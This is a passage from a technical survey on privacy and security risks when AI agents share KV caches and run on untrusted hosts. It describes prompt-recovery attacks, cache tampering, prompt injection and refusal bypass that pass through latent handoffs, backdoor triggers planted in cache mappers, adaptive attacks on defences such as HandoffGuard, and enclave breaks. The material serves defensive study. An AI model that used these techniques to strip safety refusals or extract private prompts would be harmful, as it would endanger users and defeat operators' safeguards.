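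Cache entries computed before the assistant opened the record can't depend on it, so the assistant could safely share them if the earlier text contained no other secrets.

Brito and Baquero's results suggest that caches carry evidence from one agent to another. They gave several specialists different clues to each of 65 problems. A coordinator that received the specialists' caches along with short written statements solved 22 problems, while a text-based team solved 15, a difference too small to be conclusive. They also tested 21 problems that the cache-sharing team had answered correctly, and removing one essential specialist changed the answer in 10.

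### Recovering prompts from internal state

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a model's internal state almost always identifies its prompt exactly. If s and s′ are different prompts, and r(s) is the last layer's vector for the last token of s, then with probability one

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s) ≠ r(s′).

The proof treats the squared distance between r(s) and r(s′) as a function of the model's weights. This function is real analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. Some weights give the two prompts different values of r, so the function is not zero for all weights. Randomly drawn weights fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one, and training by gradient descent doesn't move them into it.

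The theorem covers standard transformers with smooth components. Its guarantee can fail if the numbers are rounded to low precision or if someone manually gives two tokens the same vector. In billions of comparisons on six models, no two prompts produced the same state.

The theorem guarantees that the last vector alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that vector to future work. Their algorithm, SIPIT, needs the vectors for every position in one layer. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first vector, then repeats this for each later token. Guessing one token at a time avoids a search over all possible prompts.

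Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested this kind of recovery on GPT-2, a small, older model, using ten-token prompts. Their own method recovered 97.5 per cent of 200 prompts exactly, at 27.5 seconds per token. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts they gave it, at 0.65 seconds per token. Their method's errors were mostly on common function words, while names and other informative words were recovered almost perfectly. An attacker could also tell which recoveries had failed without knowing the original prompt, because a wrong token does not reproduce the vectors that follow.

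Luo and colleagues attacked KV caches directly, using 1,000 samples of real conversations with chatbots. Their most effective method also guesses one token at a time and compares caches, after profiling the model on known inputs. The table shows how closely the recovered text matched the original, measured by BERTScore, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Source of the cache | Weights the attacker had | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
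| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B and three Llama 3 models | The same | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The same | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | The original Llama 3.1 8B | 0.894 | 0.258 | 0.762 |
| Llama 2 7B | LLaMA 7B, a separately trained model | 0.075 | 0.062 | 0.060 |

Each figure comes from a single layer, so an attacker doesn't need the whole cache, but does need the model's weights or closely related ones. This requirement would protect a cache stolen from a company with a private model, but not a latent handoff between copies of the same model, because the receiver must have those weights to use the cache. Baser and colleagues found that a cache translated by a mapper still leaks the prompt.

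### Scrambling a stored cache

Luo and colleagues also proposed a defence, KV-Cloak, for caches that pass through storage that other parties can read. They argued that encrypting such large caches would be too slow. KV-Cloak instead divides the cache into blocks, shuffles the entries in each block at random, and disguises them with secret matrices, which the legitimate system can reverse. A block of 16 tokens can be shuffled into 16! orders, or about 21 trillion. KV-Cloak reduced the output of all their attacks to noise.

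*When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a new attack that defeats KV-Cloak. It assumes the attacker can submit prompts to the same system and read the scrambled caches. If a prompt repeats one token, its first-layer value vectors are all identical, so shuffling them changes nothing. Shuffling then moves only a marker that KV-Cloak adds to one row, so there are 16 distinguishable states instead of 21 trillion. From the differences between these states, the attacker can work out the secret matrices, which KV-Cloak also uses for other people's prompts.

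On 3,000 real prompts, the attack recovered every token in each block. It did not recover their order, but a language model could usually predict it well enough to restore most of the meaning. Even without the order, the attacker could pick the right password, card number or similar value from 100 candidates 97.5 per cent of the time. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the flaw.

Yi and colleagues recommend authenticated encryption, which hides the data and detects changes to it, and they ran it successfully in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Encryption would hide a cache from a relay or a storage provider, but not from the peer agent that is meant to use the cache, because that agent must decrypt it first.

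### LCGuard

*LCGuard* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) is designed to limit what the receiver itself can recover. Before an agent sends its cache, a small trained network alters the keys and values, which is meant to remove private details while keeping what the next agent needs.

Training is a contest between this transformation and a decoder that tries to reconstruct the private input. Let L_task measure how badly the team performs its task, and L_rec how badly the decoder reconstructs the secret. The two take turns:

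- the decoder adjusts itself to minimise L_rec;
- the transformation adjusts itself to minimise L_task − β·L_rec.

The weight β sets how much task performance the designer will give up for privacy. (The reconstruction term has the opposite sign in the paper's main formula, but the paper's description and training algorithm match the version here.) After training, the designer discards the decoder and keeps the transformation.

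The decoder receives everything the agents send one another in the full-system version, and data from one connection at a time in the per-agent version. Asif and colleagues compared both versions with unprotected sharing and two rival methods, PrivAct and ADAPT. PrivAct trains agents to avoid private details in their outputs but leaves the caches unchanged, while ADAPT adds random noise to the caches.

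The table gives results for Qwen3-4B with agents working in a chain. The chain has four agents on PrivacyLens, a benchmark of privacy violations by agents, and three on AgentLeak. An attack succeeds if a language-model judge labels the decoder's reconstruction as having the same meaning as the private input. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Method | PrivacyLens: attack success | PrivacyLens: task score | AgentLeak: attack success | AgentLeak: task score |
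| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unprotected caches | 0.871 | 0.720 | 0.880 | 0.640 |
| PrivAct | 0.845 | 0.700 | 0.790 | 0.531 |
| ADAPT | 0.332 | 0.420 | 0.413 | 0.330 |
| LCGuard, per agent | 0.259 | 0.671 | 0.291 | 0.582 |
| LCGuard, full system | 0.216 | 0.710 | 0.259 | 0.629 |

On PrivacyLens, full-system LCGuard prevented about three-quarters of the attacks that succeeded without it and barely lowered the task score. A separate helpfulness rating fell further, from 0.780 to 0.710. LCGuard ran 3.6 times as fast as a text-based team, compared with 4.1 times for unprotected caches.

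PrivAct's results show why checking outputs is not enough. On PrivacyLens, PrivAct cut the benchmark's leak rate from 0.580 to 0.180, but the decoder still recovered the private input 84.5 per cent of the time. ADAPT protected the caches much better, but its noise also destroyed information needed for the task.

For Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, each method's attack success and helpfulness scores in the paper are identical on PrivacyLens and AgentLeak, which separate tests would be very unlikely to produce. The results for different values of β also don't match the main table, even though both are labelled as the same Qwen3-4B experiment. The Qwen3-4B figures above don't repeat across benchmarks, but an independent replication would make them more trustworthy.

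### Why a failed decoder does not prove the secret is gone

Even if the scores are accurate, they apply only to the decoders tested. Asif and colleagues varied the decoder's strength in a separate test with a lower β. A simple network succeeded 28.5 per cent of the time, a two-layer transformer 32.0 per cent, and a four-layer transformer 36.5 per cent. These results show no sign of a limit at four layers, and a real attacker can train a larger decoder after seeing how the defence works.

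Information theory makes the point exact. Let s be the secret and m the cache that the receiver gets. The amount that m reveals about s is

I(s; m) = H(s) − H(s | m),

where H(s) is the uncertainty about the secret beforehand and H(s | m) is what remains for an ideal observer who has the cache. No decoder's average loss can be lower than H(s | m), so H(s) minus that loss can only underestimate the leak. A good decoder proves that at least a certain amount leaks. A bad one proves nothing, because the failure may lie in the decoder. Asif and colleagues accept this when they make their measure of leakage depend on a sufficiently strong adversary.

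LCGuard's design gives more specific grounds for doubt. For each key vector k, the transformation computes

k′ = k + W₂ σ(W₁ LN(k)),

where LN rescales the vector, W₁ compresses it to a quarter of its length, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and W₂ expands the result to full length again. Value vectors get the same treatment. Asif and colleagues say that the compression restricts how much private detail gets through, but it restricts only the correction, and the original k is still part of the sum. Since the correction has only a quarter as many dimensions as k, it can't affect k in the other three-quarters. An attacker who knew or could estimate W₂ could ignore the altered directions and compare the rest with guesses, one token at a time. That would probably be enough to tell most tokens apart.

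According to the implementation notes, the transformation also acts on the keys and values of the final layer, whereas LatentMAS sends the caches of all layers. If the other layers are sent unaltered, the receiver can try to recover the prompt from one of them, since Luo and colleagues recovered prompts from single layers. Their token-by-token search is also a different kind of attack from the trained decoders that LCGuard learned to defeat. KV-Cloak had likewise stopped every attack its designers tried.

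A sender can get a stronger guarantee by building a separate cache. An abstraction firewall first produces the text that the receiver may see, such as "step-free room: yes". A fresh copy of the model, with no access to the medical record, processes only that text, and the sender shares the resulting cache. If the text satisfies delimited release, so does the cache, because it is computed only from the permitted text and the model's weights. No decoder, however strong, can then recover the diagnosis from the cache. But the sender has to process the shared text a second time, and the receiver gets none of the reasoning that depended on the record.

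## What shared internal state does to the model that receives it

Building a cache only from permitted text protects the sender's secrets. The receiver still faces a separate risk, because it generates output from a state that the sender computed, using text the receiver never processed itself.

Suppose the traveller's assistant runs on a large model trained to ignore instructions planted in web pages. To save money, it has a smaller model read the travel company's page and takes back that model's KV cache instead of a summary. Baser and colleagues describe a coding assistant that works this way. The large model answers from the cache, so its training is never applied to the page itself. Such defences make a model represent trusted instructions and outside data differently as it reads. Whether a model refuses a harmful request also depends largely on what it computes while reading the request.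 After a latent handoff, the sender has done the reading, so both the defence and the refusal depend on the sender.

The receiver also can't inspect what it has accepted, so a cache may hold something quite different from the message that comes with it.

### Altered caches

Brito and Baquero tested both the benefit and the danger of sharing caches among specialists that each held different clues to a problem. On their 65 problems, the team that shared caches gave more correct answers than the team that exchanged text, but the difference was inconclusive. A score that gives partial credit for overlapping words rose more convincingly, from 0.369 with text to 0.486 with caches. The benefit was clearer on 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from more than one document. Exact answers rose from 24.4 to 45.0 per cent with Qwen3-4B and from 37.8 to 52.8 per cent with Qwen3-8B. The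 text team exchanged only short statements, so longer messages might have closed part of the gap.

They then compromised one specialist on each of the 65 problems. In one test, the specialist argued for a wrong answer. In the others, its written statement stayed the same and only the latent thoughts in its cache changed.

| What the compromised specialist sent | Problems solved | With a check on written statements | With a check on magnitude |
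| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An honest cache | 21 | | |
| A lie | 15 | 13 | |
| Random values | 0 | 10 | 22 |
| Values scaled up to an abnormal size | 0 | 9 | 25 |
| Values of normal size, optimised to mislead | 5 | | 5 |

One bad cache stopped the team from solving anything, even though the other specialists were honest. However, reversing the sign of the same values left the score roughly unchanged.

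The check on written statements rejected 33 of the 65 liars but also 89 of the 188 honest specialists, so it worked about as well as tossing a coin. It also could not detect an altered cache behind a plausible statement. The magnitude check compares the size of each specialist's values with those of its peers and rejects at most one specialist. It rejected every random or scaled-up cache and no honest one. But it rejected none of the 65 caches that an attacker had optimised while keeping the size of their values normal. A trained detector did no better once the attacker knew about it.

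The optimised attack needed the coordinator's weights and a separate calculation for each problem. When Brito and Baquero reused changes prepared for other problems, the damage was much smaller. The attack is therefore hard for an outsider, but easier when both sides run the same open model.

### What a signature proves

A more reliable defence is to check that nobody changed the cache after it left the sender. Brito and Baquero's version works as follows:

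1. The specialist computes a hash of its cache.
2. It writes a manifest containing that hash, its own identity, the session, the model, the cache's dimensions and a hash of its written statement.
3. It computes a tag from the manifest and a secret key: tag = HMAC-SHA256(key, manifest).
4. The coordinator, which holds the same key, repeats the calculation and rejects the cache if anything differs.

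HMAC is a standard method for authenticating messages, and nobody without the key can make a valid tag for a changed manifest. In a replay of recorded runs, the HMAC check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. Sound cryptography should produce perfect scores, so these results mainly show that the software works. The recordings held only descriptions of the caches, but separate tests on actual tensors confirmed that changing a single value causes a rejection.

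Once the cache is rejected, the coordinator can ignore the affected specialist or use that specialist's written statement instead. It solved 22 of the 65 problems when it ignored the specialist and 12 when it used the statement. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the two policies gave almost the same result, with 45 and 46 correct answers respectively.

A valid tag shows that the cache came from someone who holds the key and that it arrived unchanged. But a malicious sender also holds the key, so it can compute a harmful cache, hash it, sign it and pass every check. A travel company's agent may be such a sender. Public-key signatures have the same limit. Attestation could add evidence that an agreed model computed the cache from some text, but the receiver still wouldn't know what that text contained.

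### A watermark inside the cache

*KVMARK*, from November 2026, tries to cover some of what a signature misses by hiding a watermark in the cache's own numbers. Each agent has a secret key, which selects 16 of the 128 numbers in every key and value vector and a pattern σ of +1s and −1s. The software adds a small amount α to each selected number v, with the sign given by the pattern:

v′ = v + ασ.

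A checker with the same key multiplies by the pattern again. Because σ² = 1, this gives

σv′ = σv + α.

With the right key, the σv terms roughly cancel over many numbers and α remains, while with a wrong key α cancels too. In 1,500 handoffs, the right key always scored at least 0.291 and a wrong key never scored above 0.007. The watermark made no clear difference to accuracy on four benchmarks.

The most useful feature detects when an agent in a chain discards its input and substitutes its own content. Each agent adds to the cache without changing earlier entries, so the first agent's watermark should still be present at the end. If it's missing, a later agent replaced its input. The watermark was present in all 500 normal runs. When a later agent discarded its input, the checker found the first agent's watermark in at most 5 of 500 runs, even if the later agent had added a valid watermark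 of its own.

*KVMARK* also describes its watermark as fragile, meaning that any change large enough to affect the receiver's reasoning will disrupt it. Its own results contradict this:

| Change to the cache | Accuracy on school mathematics | Watermark score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.4% | 0.307 |
| Compression to 8 bits | 93.0% | 0.296 |
| Steering of keys and values | 1.4% | 0.302 |
| Weak noise in the values | 0.0% | 0.291 |
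| Strong noise in keys and values | 1.0% | 0.036 |

A cache passes if it scores above 0.01, so all of these caches pass. The paper reports 100 per cent detection under attack, but the checker was detecting the watermark, not the attack. Raising the threshold would not solve the problem, because harmless compression lowers the score more than the steering that ruins the team's answers does, so compressed caches would be rejected first.

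That steering method comes from *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (2026), which showed that a change to internal state can reproduce the effect of a malicious text without the text. The method did more damage at handoffs between agents than elsewhere. The attacker needs access to the agents' internal states, and some of the attacks leave traces a monitor could detect, such as unusual magnitudes.

The watermark located tampering when the researchers compared altered caches with clean copies, layer by layer, but a real receiver has no clean copy. Brito and Baquero's tag is therefore better for detecting tampering in transit, and the watermark is useful mainly for finding agents that discard their input. The watermark can't expose a malicious agent that keeps its input and adds misleading content after it.

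The scheme also assumes that one operator holds a master key and that all the agents share an architecture, so it doesn't suit a connection between two companies. It is slow too, taking 378 milliseconds to add and check the watermark for 14 tokens. The time grows in proportion to length, so 1,000 tokens would take about 27 seconds, though a better implementation could cut this substantially.

### Planted instructions in an honest cache

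A tag or watermark does not help when an honest sender has processed a malicious page, because the cache then accurately records the page, including the planted instruction.

Baser and colleagues tested this with Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its developers trained to ignore instructions in a part of the prompt reserved for outside data. The AlpacaFarm benchmark supplied 208 tasks with a planted instruction to print a fixed phrase, in eight variants. The TaskTracker benchmark supplied 3,000 questions about paragraphs that contained an unrelated task.

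On AlpacaFarm, Meta-SecAlign followed 0.4 per cent of the planted instructions when it read the text itself. When the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B read the text instead and passed on its cache, which Meta-SecAlign can use without translation, Meta-SecAlign followed 31.9 per cent. That is almost as many as the ordinary model follows alone (34.7 per cent). Meta-SecAlign's scores on general tests stayed about the same. Nearly all of its protection must therefore depend on how it reads the outside text.

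A cheaper subagent usually runs on a different model, and then a mapper has to translate its cache. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026) describes the simplest type, from NVIDIA, which uses a separate linear map for each attention head. If X holds the source model's vectors and Y holds the vectors that the target model computes for the same tokens, the map W minimises

‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²,

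where the second term keeps W from growing too large. This problem has an exact solution, known as ridge regression, so the mapper needs no gradual training. The formula treats all errors in proportion to their size. A small error can matter a great deal if it affects the part of the representation that makes the target refuse a request or ignore an instruction, but the fit gives that part no special weight.

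The translation is imperfect even when judged by accuracy, the usual measure. NVIDIA reports that it retains 73 to 98 per cent of the receiver's accuracy, but this range covers only its best pairs of models.

Baser and colleagues used this mapper and three others: a small neural network (MLP), another linear design called CacheBridge, and SwaT, which uses attention and can connect models with different tokenizers. They fitted each mapper once to general web text (the published default) and once to chat conversations. The subagent was Llama 3.2 3B, which on its own follows 42.7 per cent of the AlpacaFarm instructions. The table shows how many planted instructions Meta-SecAlign followed.

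| What read the outside text | AlpacaFarm | TaskTracker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-SecAlign itself | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no mapper | 31.9% | 19.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ridge mapper (web text / chat) | 29.7% / 28.1% | 12.4% / 14.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, CacheBridge (web text / chat) | 26.2% / 12.5% | 6.8% / 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MLP (web text / chat) | 27.3% / 1.9% | 8.7% / 20.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SwaT (web text / chat) | 29.1% / 44.2% | 6.7% / 17.6% |

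The four default mappers gave similar results on AlpacaFarm, between 26 and 30 per cent, and the chat version of SwaT reached 44.2 per cent. The 1.9 per cent figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model often refused the whole request with that mapper. The same mapper gave the worst result on TaskTracker.

Baser and colleagues fitted these mappers to the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, and a mapper fitted to Meta-SecAlign might preserve more of its resistance. They doubt that it would restore the defence, since most of the protection disappeared even without a mapper. Hardening the model that reads the page is an obvious remedy, but they tested only an undefended subagent, so how much of a hardened model's resistance would survive translation is still unknown.

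### Harmful requests through a mapper

The researchers also measured how often a model answers harmful requests it should refuse. They used 240 requests from the HarmBench benchmark and a classifier to judge the answers. They paired a smaller source model with a larger target model in each of three model families. With four mapper types and two kinds of text for fitting the mappers, this gave 24 settings. Changes in the table are in percentage points.

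| Source → target | Harmful requests answered natively | Change with no attacker | Change with an untrusted source | School mathematics, native → mapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B → 32B | 18.8% | −7.5 to +12.5 | +33.3 to +42.5 | 92.0% → 79.2–87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B → Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | −15.8 to +16.7 | +16.3 to +40.0 | 88.8% → 42.8–74.8% |
| Ministral 3 8B → 14B | 25.0% | +2.5 to +24.6 | +23.8 to +45.4 | 88.0% → 73.6–90.4% |

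Harmful compliance rose significantly in 13 of the 24 settings without an attacker, using an ordinary source model and a plain request. In seven of those, the target model's rate was also significantly higher than the source model's, so the smaller source model's weaker refusals don't fully explain the increase.

The handoff sometimes made the target safer. Four of the eight Llama mappers significantly reduced harmful compliance, by up to 15.8 points, but only two of these reductions held when the target chose its words partly at random, as deployed models usually do. The target still answered nearly all of a set of safe requests, so it wasn't refusing everything. The lower compliance may reflect a loss of capability, since a less capable model also gives less useful harmful answers. The mapper that reduced harmful compliance the most also lowered the target's mathematics score by 22 points.

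Lost capability doesn't explain the increases, though. Across the 24 settings, mappers that cost more accuracy in mathematics tended to raise harmful compliance less.

An untrusted source raised harmful compliance in all 24 settings. The researchers replaced the source with a public copy modified to remove its tendency to refuse, and left the mapper and the target unchanged. In one Qwen test, the altered 14B model answered 187 requests that the 32B model refuses on its own. Through the handoff, the 32B model answered 123 of them. It kept most of its general ability, so a routine capability test would not have revealed the problem. These figures are a lower bound for this kind of attacker, who could also write harmful values directly into the cache.

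Other attacks also got stronger. Published templates for getting around refusals had success rates up to 69.2 points higher than against the target alone. Passing the cache back and forth between the two models before the answer raised harmful compliance in 16 settings. With one mapper, an attacker who knew all the weights and optimised text against the whole path succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time on every target. A standard attack on the target alone succeeded at most 65 per cent of the time. Transfers between different model families and from large models to small ones showed similar weaknesses.

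Mappers fitted to chat text were usually more susceptible to templates and repeated switching than those fitted to web pages, and chat text is the natural choice for a chat product.

### Lost capability, leaked prompts and hidden triggers

Every mapper lowered the target's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 3.0 to 14.4 points. The losses grow if agents keep passing the cache on, because each mapper translates a cache that is already distorted. After six handoffs, accuracy in mathematics had fallen by 28.0 to 92.4 points, depending on the models and mapper. In one case it dropped from about 91 to 8 per cent after three handoffs, while the MMLU score stayed at 71.2 per cent. MMLU needs only one token per answer, so an operator who relied on a test like that would miss the failure.

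Translating a cache for another model doesn't hide the prompt either. Baser and colleagues mapped caches of 500 invented private records, each with ten fields such as a name or a diagnosis. With the default Qwen mapper, an observer who knew only the public target model recovered 94.6 per cent of the tokens and every field of every record. Llama mappers were less faithful, so the observer recovered names and diagnoses but missed most long numbers. Any useful mapper has to reproduce the target's first-layer entries, which identify the tokens. Leaving out the early layers would not be enough, because a trained probe recovered 51 to 86 per cent of the tokens from deeper layers of mapped Qwen caches.

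A mapper is also a new component that somebody can tamper with. A person who supplies part of its fitting data can plant a hidden trigger. With one such mapper, the receiving model complied with between 38.3 and 49.2 per cent of harmful requests when the trigger was present, compared with 20.8 per cent with a clean mapper. Without the trigger, the tampered mapper looked safer than the clean one and did as well on general tests, so an operator choosing between them would probably have picked the tampered one.

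### HandoffGuard

Baser and colleagues first tried two simpler defences. Adding examples of refusals to a mapper's fitting data cut harmful compliance with an untrusted source from 51.6 to about 32 per cent, well above the native rate of 20.5 per cent. VReparo, an existing method that pulls translated values towards the target's own, left rates as high as 58.8 per cent.

Their own defence, HandoffGuard, is a small trained network on the receiver's side. Like LCGuard, which works at the sender's end to protect privacy, it adds a correction to each key and value:

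[k; v] ← [k; v] + r U g(D[k/‖k‖; v/‖v‖]).

Here k and v combine the keys and values from all heads in a layer. D compresses them to 64 numbers, g is a fixed nonlinear function, U expands the result back to the original length, and r scales it to the size of the token's vectors.

During training, the target model first reads a request itself and writes its normal reply. When the target then answers from the mapped cache, the guard learns to make the target's word probabilities match those of the normal reply over the first 32 tokens. This trains the guard so that the target refuses what it would have refused on its own and answers everything else. The standard version trains against both an ordinary source model and one with its refusals removed. A stricter version also trains against disturbed inputs.

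The table shows harmful compliance with an untrusted source. In the last column, the attacker knows the stricter guard's weights and fine-tunes the source model to defeat it.

| Target | Native | No guard | Standard guard | Stricter guard | Stricter guard, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3 14B | 25.0% | 57.1% | 26.2% | 9.2% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.8% | 60.4% | 23.3% | 16.2% | 87.5% |
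| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 51.7% | 26.7% | 14.6% | 75.0% |

The standard guard brought harmful compliance to within 4.5 points of the native rate in every model family, with little or no loss of general ability. On long prompts, the delay it added was at most 8.2 per cent of the time the target model would have needed to read the text itself. The stricter guard reduced harmful compliance further but refused too much, rejecting 87.4 per cent of harmless role-play requests on Llama.

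These results come from the altered source models that the guard had trained against, and Baser and colleagues make no claim about other source models. On Llama, the guards even made one class of template more effective than it is natively.

The researchers measured an internal signal associated with refusal. An untrusted source lowers this signal in the target, and the guard restores it to nearly its native level. The adaptive attack gets past the guard even though the signal stays high. After the adaptive fine-tuning, the cache makes the target begin its answer with a phrase of agreement, and the target then continues the answer. An attacker who fine-tuned the source without knowing about the guard failed, so the guard's weights have to stay secret. A single operator can keep them secret, but this is harder to guarantee if many customers run the same guard.

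HandoffGuard also does little to restore resistance to planted instructions. On AlpacaFarm, the standard version cut the share of planted instructions that Meta-SecAlign followed from 29.6 to 10.0 per cent, and the stricter version cut it to zero, but both did so by making the model refuse. With the stricter version, the model refused 18 per cent of clean inputs and 94 per cent of those containing a planted instruction, so a hostile web page could still stop the assistant from working.

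### How far the results carry

All the models in these experiments had open weights and between 3 and 32 billion parameters. The largest commercial models are probably much bigger and have had more safety training. The largest target, Qwen3 32B, was no less vulnerable to an untrusted source than the smaller ones, but the three pairs differ in more than size, so they can't show a trend. The targets also answered 19 to 30 per cent of the harmful requests natively. A model that natively answers almost none might lose fewer of its refusals, or it might lose more because it has more to lose. Testing such a model would be the only way to find out.

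The test without a mapper is the best reason to expect the problem elsewhere. The protection disappeared even though the source was honest and there was no translation error. Any model whose resistance depends on how it reads its input is likely to have the same weakness, whatever its size. Developers who rely on this kind of training should assume, until they have tested it, that its protection will not survive a latent handoff.

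Deployed systems often have other protections. A filter can check a request before the source model reads it, and another can check the answer, because both are text. Limits on the agent's authority don't depend on the cache. The experiments measured only what the model did, mostly in single replies, so they don't show how often an agent with tools would take a harmful action.

Exposure is also limited for now. Coding assistants already delegate work to subagents, but they usually get text back. An outsider can't feed a cache to a commercial model unless its provider accepts one. This may change. Baser and colleagues report that companies are starting to sell cache translation as a service, and some fit the mapper to data the customer supplies.

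An operator who controls every model in a chain can test the whole path and authenticate each cache. A receiver dealing with another company's agent can't test the whole path, and authenticating the cache does little good if that agent is hostile. The receiver can ask for the text instead and read it with its own model, but it then loses the time that sharing the cache was meant to save.

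## What happens when one system surrounds another

A receiver that refuses a cache and reads the text itself still needs a computer it can trust to run its model and checks, and that computer may belong to someone else. A surrounding system is a host, platform or relay that carries all of another system's inputs and outputs. If the travel company also operates the platform that runs the traveller's assistant, the assistant's firewall, labels and policy checks can all work as designed and still fail, because the company supplies everything they examine.

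### The malicious-host problem

In the 1990s, programmers planned "mobile agents", programs that would move from one company's server to another and run on each, for instance to compare air fares. Most researchers worried about protecting the server from the agent. In *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents* (1997), Yee pointed out that the agent needs protection too. Under the standard designs, a malicious server sees the agent's complete internal state, so the agent can't keep a cryptographic key secret. Yee thought the integrity of the agent's computation was perhaps even more critical than its privacy. Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle later wrote in a survey that untrusted hosts seemed to be the hardest security problem for mobile agents.

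A host has five powers over a program that it runs. It can:

- read the program's memory, including any keys;
- alter its code, its data or the messages it receives;
- copy it and run several copies at once;
- rewind it to an earlier saved state, so that it forgets what has happened since;
- starve it of computing time or messages.

Rewinding defeats limits that a program enforces on itself. Suppose encryption hides the budget from the host. The assistant allows each company one question about the budget and records in its memory which companies have asked. The host saves the memory, asks whether €1,000 would be acceptable, restores the saved copy and asks about another amount. Eleven runs are again enough to find the exact ceiling, and in every run the assistant finds no record of an earlier question.

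A program can't detect every deception by its host just by checking more carefully. Any check depends only on what the program observes, so if a hostile host can supply exactly what an honest host would have supplied, the check must accept both or reject both. A useful defence must depend on something the host can't produce, such as a signature made with a key it doesn't hold.

### Computing with encrypted functions

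Sander and Tschudin (1998) proposed using homomorphic encryption to hide a program, rather than its data, from the host that runs it. The owner encrypts a function f, the host applies the encrypted version to its own input x, and only the owner can decrypt the result.

For example, suppose the traveller's secret scoring rule is f(x) = 3x + 7, where x is a figure that the hotel holds. She encrypts 3 and 7 and sends them to the hotel's server. If x is 10, the server adds ten copies of the encrypted 3 to the encrypted 7, which gives an encryption of 37. The hotel learns neither the rule nor the score. The traveller decrypts the result to get 37 and, since she knows the rule, can work out that x was 10, so the method protects her rule but not the hotel's figure.

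Sander and Tschudin had methods for polynomials and rational functions, not for arbitrary programs. Modern homomorphic encryption covers far more, but with the slowdown described earlier. The host can still deny the program resources or run it on a false x.

The method also doesn't suit an agent that has to act on the spot. *Cryptographic security for mobile code* argues that the method works only if the owner alone learns the result. If the assistant has to book a room whenever the score passes 40, the host must learn whether the score passed. The host can then try invented values of x and see where the answer changes, without decrypting anything. The paper concludes that code of this kind needs a third party that both sides trust at least minimally. Endsuleit and Mie (2002), in *Protecting Co-operating Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts*, instead generated a set of agents that carry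 out one task jointly. Spreading the work over several hosts helps only while enough of them are honest and don't collude.

### The limits of obfuscation

A different approach is to scramble the program so that the host can run it and use its output but learn nothing else. In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no general method can do this. An obfuscator turns a program P into a program O(P) with the same input-output behaviour. They examined a goal called a virtual black box, which requires that anyone who holds O(P) can efficiently compute only what they could have computed by submitting inputs to P and reading the outputs.

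The core of the proof uses two long random numbers, α and β, and two programs:

- C returns β when its input is α, and 0 for every other input.
- D takes another program as its input, runs it on α for a limited time, and returns 1 if the answer is β and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can only submit inputs to C and D will almost certainly never guess α, so C looks like a program that always returns 0. But someone who has a working copy of C, however scrambled, can give that copy to D as input. D returns 1 for C and 0 for the program that always returns 0, so the copy reveals a fact that access to inputs and outputs does not. Barak and colleagues then combine C and D into one program that no obfuscator can protect.

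Such programs are contrived. The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works on every program, but it may still be possible to hide some useful kinds of program, or a particular assistant. Even if the program were a perfect black box, the host could copy it, rewind it, withhold computing resources from it, and query it any number of times.

### Control from below and through replies

In 2006, Samuel King and colleagues demonstrated SubVirt, which placed a hypervisor (a program that runs whole operating systems as its guests) beneath an existing operating system. The operating system and its security software kept running, but they had access only to the machine that the hypervisor presented. The attacker first needed enough control of the computer to change how it started up. The hypervisor could be detected through timing differences or by a check started from separate media before the hypervisor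 loaded.

In 2013, Stephen Checkoway and Hovav Shacham described Iago attacks, which target programs whose memory is protected from a hostile kernel, the core of the operating system. Such a program still relies on the kernel for services such as memory, files and the time. Checkoway and Shacham showed that false replies from the kernel could lead the program to undermine its own security, for example by overwriting its own data, without the kernel touching the protected memory. Ordinary programs were vulnerable because they were written on the assumption that the kernel's replies could be trusted.

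A program can check some of the kernel's replies. If the kernel offers it new memory, it can confirm that the memory doesn't overlap with memory already in use. It can't check the time if the kernel is its only clock.

### Physical attacks on enclaves

Enclaves are meant to withstand a hostile kernel or hypervisor, but three attacks published in 2025 bypassed that protection by tapping the memory hardware. SecurityWeek reports that Battering RAM and WireTap used an interposer, a device placed between the processor and its memory, and worked only on older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail does the same for DDR5, which the newest Intel and AMD enclaves use. The Hacker News (2025) reports that its equipment costs under $1,000. The researchers used it to extract secrets from Intel's SGX and TDX and from AMD's SEV-SNP.

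As SC Media explains, these chips encrypt memory deterministically. The same value written to the same place always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values without the key. Most damagingly, the researchers extracted attestation keys. Anyone who holds one can sign a false statement that the agreed program is running in an enclave. The traveller's assistant would find the signature valid and send its secrets to the host. The researchers showed that this also breaks attestation for Nvidia's GPU enclaves, which depend on the processor's enclave.

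Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media reports that neither plans to issue mitigations. Both companies consider physical attacks out of scope for these products. That position is reasonable for a customer who rents a server from a large cloud company and trusts its staff not to open the machine, but it offers no protection against an adversary who owns the machine, such as a travel company with an enclave server in its own office.

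Some attacks need no physical access. A timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp (2023) as the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection. It also lists a flaw Google found in 2025 that let attackers load malicious microcode (the processor's internal instructions) on AMD chips. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update, but changing how a chip encrypts memory usually requires new hardware.

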